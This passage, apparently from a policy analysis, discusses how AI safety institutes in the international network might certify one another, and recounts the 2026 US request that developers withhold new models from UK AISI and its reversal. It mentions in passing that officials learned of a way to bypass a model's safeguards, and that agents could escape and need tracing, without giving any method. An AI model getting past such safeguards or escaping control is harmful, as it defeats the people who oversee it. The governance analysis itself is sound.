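The joint exercises already serve some of the same purpose as the measurement institutes' comparisons, since members have run common tests and checked some of each other's grading. The Network could build on them with fairly little extra work by publishing a short entry for each institute that lists what it has shown it can do, with the date and the evidence. Kenya's entry might include writing fraud tests and grading answers in Kiswahili, but not running cyber tests. Such an entry would be more useful to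 a partner than Kenya's name on a list, and fairer to Kenya.

The evidence for such entries would come from institutes separately testing the same model. If the model's weights are public, every institute can download an identical copy, whereas a physical standard can wear or get damaged as it travels between laboratories. But the results would soon be out of date. An institute that did well with a chatbot in 2025 may struggle with an agent that works for days, so an entry should probably expire after a year or two, much sooner than a security certificate.

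The Network could also borrow the distinction between authorising and consuming participants, with each institute declaring whether it runs tests or mainly uses other members' results. Unlike the core and associate tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed, this wouldn't reserve votes for one group, or group countries that lack expertise with countries the others distrust. Some governments might choose the simpler role of using results, as Britain did with security certificates.

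An institute's ability to keep secrets needs a separate check. Visitors could inspect its security and report privately to partners considering sharing sensitive material with it, though a good report would be weaker evidence than a good result in a measurement comparison.

Requiring members to accept one another's results would be premature. Unlike measurement institutes, which can trace their results to agreed units, AI testers have no agreed unit of danger. Two careful teams can still get quite different scores for the same model, so members would sometimes have to accept results that reflect the testing method rather than the model.

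### Would audits slow or politicise the Network?

Recognition schemes move slowly. Poland became a consuming participant in the Common Criteria in December 2018 and an authorising one in February 2023, though its own preparations may account for much of that gap. The measurement arrangement needed a transition period after 1999, and in 2006 *Practical Experience of the CIPM MRA* (Redgrave, 2006) still described challenges ahead for Britain's measurement institute and others. A further review produced CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), and BIPM published the revised rules in January 2021. AI developers release new models every few months, so an assessment of how an institute tests them could be out of date before the members approved it.

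The staff time looks more manageable. If four people spent two weeks at each of the ten members once every five years, the visits would take 80 weeks of work, or 16 weeks a year across the Network, which is about a third of one full-time job. Preparation, reports and security clearance would add to this, perhaps several times over, and the host's staff would have to spend time on the visit too. The burden would be greater for an institute with thirty staff than for UK AISI. But it is small enough that the members could start with one or two volunteers and see whether they learned anything from the visits.

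The political objection is stronger. A government could use an audit to embarrass a rival or learn how the rival's institute works, and reviewers might be reluctant to fail an ally. The result could also depend on who had a veto. In the measurement arrangement, one region can block a revised claim by voting against it. That is tolerable for a claim about voltage, where the dispute is technical and the committee can send experts to settle it. A veto would be riskier if the United States and a smaller member disagreed about whether the smaller member could protect an American model.

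The measurement institutes have a partial remedy. Each institute has the main responsibility for withdrawing claims that its results don't support, and the public database omits claims it has temporarily withdrawn. This spares the institute embarrassment and makes honesty easier. Outsiders can't tell whether an institute has withdrawn a claim or never made it, but they can still see which abilities it currently claims, which is usually what they need.

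On balance, the objection is a good reason not to make a general audit a condition of membership. Such an audit would probably turn into an argument about who belongs, which the members have so far avoided. The objection is weaker against voluntary checks of particular abilities. The current arrangement is also political, since diplomacy appears to have strongly influenced the choice of members.

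Audits are least useful for judging whether a government will keep cooperating. A visiting team can read an institute's procedures and repeat its tests, but it can't learn what a future minister will decide. Partners can only look at how the government has behaved when cooperating meant giving something up, and limit the damage if it stops cooperating. Even a notice period helps a little. Under the memorandum between Australia and Canada, either country would have six months to find another partner if the other withdrew.

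## The US request to withhold models from British testers in 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to press reports, it dropped the request less than three weeks later. Britain and the United States were both founding members of the Network, and this is the clearest known case of one member limiting what another could test. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and the US government has said almost nothing about it on the record.

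### A new mission for the American institute

US policy had begun to change more than a year earlier. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its job. It was now to represent US interests abroad and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI kept its predecessor's place in the Network, but it now had to see the other members partly as governments that might regulate American companies.

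In February 2026, NIST said that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network, so partners had seven months' notice that the US government would put those interests first. The statement is weaker evidence about where the September request came from, because no report names CAISI as the source.

### Export controls in June

The US government's worries about foreign access grew after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. UK AISI tested it, and UK ministers used the findings to warn companies in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). In May, US officials expanded their own testing to understand such models before they went on sale, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

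In June the administration put export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, after officials learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, even those who worked for American AI companies, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's account of a Financial Times report. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks. The European Commission, which represents another Network member, responded that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

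About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, Gold reported in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

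Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out using this process as a licensing regime, but OpenAI's executives said the process didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. By August officials were finalising a security review, though only for closed models, whose weights developers keep private (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026). CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners given their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

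UK AISI seems to have fared fairly well in the early summer. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the British government was evidently worried about losing access to new models. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

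### Mythos 5.1 and the institute's letter

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved organisations, with looser safeguards than usual. UK AISI didn't get it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic announced that only US organisations had the model and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add domestic and international partners (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This implies that the government had some say in who got the model, but not that it had ordered the company to exclude anyone. Some British officials suspected that the US had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but couldn't confirm it, and others feared that UK AISI would stop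 getting the most advanced models altogether.

Ministers were calmer in public. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the Commons on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all* quoted Burnham as replying that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. The quoted reply did not settle the question of access. The Cabinet Office pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release the previous week.

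The Commons business and trade committee had also struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence on AI and the workforce, and Byrne didn't mention Mythos.

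De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee later that month. According to The Indian Express's account of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that UK AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

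The letter is the best official evidence about Mythos 5.1. It suggests that Anthropic hadn't singled out UK AISI, which is a reassuring sign about the institute's reputation. But it also means that UK AISI got no better treatment than any other foreign organisation, despite three years of work with developers.

### The White House request

Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither government had announced the request, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would comment on it.

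The US official gave two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", which the official described as existing policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason makes sense if a model can find unknown weaknesses in common software, because US agencies could use it to fix their own systems before more people had access to it. Only the day before, Australia had disclosed the breach of its health data portal, a recent example of the danger.

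The security risk doesn't fully explain why British testers had to wait. A small team in London would endanger American systems only if it leaked the model or its findings, or if the British government misused them. US officials may have thought this unlikely but still not wanted to take the risk. They may also have preferred a rule without exceptions, since letting Britain in early would invite the same request from Japan or Canada. The other reason, that the companies are American, is a claim that the US should go first regardless of the risk.

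A policy for "every" frontier model also seems inconsistent with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. The US may have already finished its own review of Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

The request allowed British testing before release, but only after the Americans had finished. Its effect would depend on how much time was left. If a developer shared a model 30 days before launch and the US review took 20, UK AISI would have 10 days for its own work. If the review took all 30, UK AISI would have no time to test before release, even though nobody had formally refused it access.

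The British government responded that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* quotes the government as adding, "These risks do not stop at national borders." Officials played down the likely impact.

The report came at an awkward time for Burnham, who had spent that week at the UN presenting Britain as an "honest broker" and calling for a single set of global AI standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". There is no direct evidence that the request was a rebuke to Burnham, though it could look like one. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, so the UN trip can't explain that decision.

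### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. It credited lobbying by the UK AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

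The next day, Narayan said on the record that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He also confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

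Narayan's announcement officially confirms that UK AISI had access to new models, but it shows less about the reversal than the headlines suggested. The word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost access, and ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. The announcement is also weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly received the US request, had started sharing again, because the only model Narayan named was Google's. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published the terms of any understanding, and it is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

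### What UK AISI tested in these months

The known loss is smaller than some of the coverage implied.

| Model | Developer | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | It had access | A minister's statement in Hansard |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Probably | OpenAI's safety report credited it with finding vulnerabilities |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No | The institute's letter |
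| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | The institute's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Unclear | No official statement known |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Unclear | No official statement known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Testing under way by 12 October | Narayan's announcement |

The models marked "unclear" came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, treated them as models that UK AISI wouldn't get to test. That may be right, but neither company confirmed it. UK AISI could presumably have tested the models as a customer once they were on sale, but too late to influence the launch and probably without a version with weaker safeguards.

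Only one model, Mythos 5.1, is definitely missing from British testing. According to Minval Politika, Anthropic described the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, two of the fields in which governments most want early warning. The loss is therefore more serious than a count of models tested would suggest, though it would be an exaggeration to say that Britain had lost access to frontier AI.

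### What failed

The episode mainly concerns continued cooperation, rather than the other three questions about trust (competence, secrecy and independence). In known reports, no one questions UK AISI's competence or accuses it of leaking. If anything, its record was a reason to keep it involved, since it had found several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 for OpenAI to fix. If the request had lasted, American companies and their users would have lost a useful second check.

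UK AISI had no enforceable right to the models. Developers gave it access voluntarily, British law gave it no power to demand a model, and the agreement between the two governments didn't promise access to unreleased models. UK AISI therefore needed the developer to agree and the US government not to object. It could persuade a developer by testing well and keeping secrets, but it had much less influence over the White House.

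The developers were also in a weak position to refuse. Export controls had taken Anthropic's best models off the market only three months earlier, so both firms had good reason to comply with a request from the same administration. They may also have agreed with the US government about the risks, but neither has commented, so it is impossible to tell.

Press accounts of the dispute mention no role for the Network, although Britain was its coordinator that year. The Network had no rule that the request could have broken, and both countries remained members throughout. The request also came from a part of the US government that does not belong to the Network. Even if staff at CAISI and UK AISI were on excellent terms, they might have been unable to prevent it.

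A longer interruption could also have hurt the other members. Because the US administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, they might have had no published government test of a major American model before its release.

### Whether the reversal shows that the relationship holds

The episode can also be read more favourably. Close allies often quarrel, and a good relationship should let them settle quarrels quickly. Britain persuaded the White House to change course within weeks, apparently without making a public concession. Washington might not have responded to a government it trusted less. Narayan told reporters that the relationship with the United States was long-standing and built on trust, and the outcome gives that claim some support.

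Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the reversal took 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it took 40 days. Frontier developers released several models in that time, so even a short interruption can cover a whole round of launches.

The solution seems to have depended on a minister's lobbying. Narayan himself was cautious about how long it would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." The US could renew the request under a new national cyber director or after a worse incident than the one in Australia.

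The reversal is decent evidence that the US government values British testing, but poor evidence that Britain can count on continued access. How the US handles the next American model that is unusually good at cyberattacks will be more informative. If UK AISI receives that model before release without new lobbying, the favourable reading will look much stronger. If Narayan has to negotiate for each model, UK AISI will have access only for as long as the White House finds it convenient.

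Britain may also have become more cautious. Some British politicians want stricter regulation of American developers, according to NDTV Profit, but a government that has just regained access to their models has a reason to hesitate. There is no sign that this has affected any test result or policy, but outsiders would find such an effect hard to detect.

### Britain's plan for "middle powers"

Britain started looking for other partners before the dispute. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). UK AISI's test of Mythos that month had made other governments keen to learn from it. Kendall insisted the plan should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control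 about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

That figure also shows the limits of the plan. France, Germany and Canada can contribute researchers, languages, money and test methods, but they can't replace Mythos 5.1. They could help by asking for access together. A developer might find it harder to refuse several large markets than one, although the White House could still ask it to refuse.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it, and he offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of its principles would be that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

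The United States belongs to the G20, so signing that principle would make it more awkward for the country to keep foreign testers out. But the independent experts could all be American, and a political compact would probably let each government choose them. Trump's hostility to global standards is another obstacle. The leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

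### Depending less on early access

The most direct solution would be a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. In July 2025, when an MP asked whether the government planned to give UK AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Developers might also delay launching in Britain, or the US government might forbid them to comply.

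Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer UK AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access to models. They want it to support Britain's private testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool. The institute would also help set requirements for private testing firms. These could matter most for critical infrastructure, where the government may not want to rely on foreign testers. Supporting the industry would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

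They also suggest more research with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They argue that Britain is well placed for this because UK AISI belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. A method for tracing a rogue agent to its operator could help a government that suffers a breach like Australia's, and UK AISI could work on one without access to unreleased models.

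These proposals would make UK AISI more useful when a developer or the US government refused it access. They would not replace early testing, because a tracing system helps after an agent has escaped, while a test before release might stop the developer from deploying the agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff. The people who could improve Inspect are probably mostly the same people who would test the next model.

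Britain could also try to build more of its own technology. The government is investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware, according to the minister's June statement in the Lords. The writer Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain leverage by working with open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. A strong British developer would give ministers something to offer in negotiations, but it would take years to build, and £1.6 billion is small by the standards of the leading companies.

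Open-weight models would help UK AISI sooner, since it can download and test them for as long as it likes without permission. But the American models at the centre of the dispute are closed, so UK AISI would still need early access to warn the British government about them before release.
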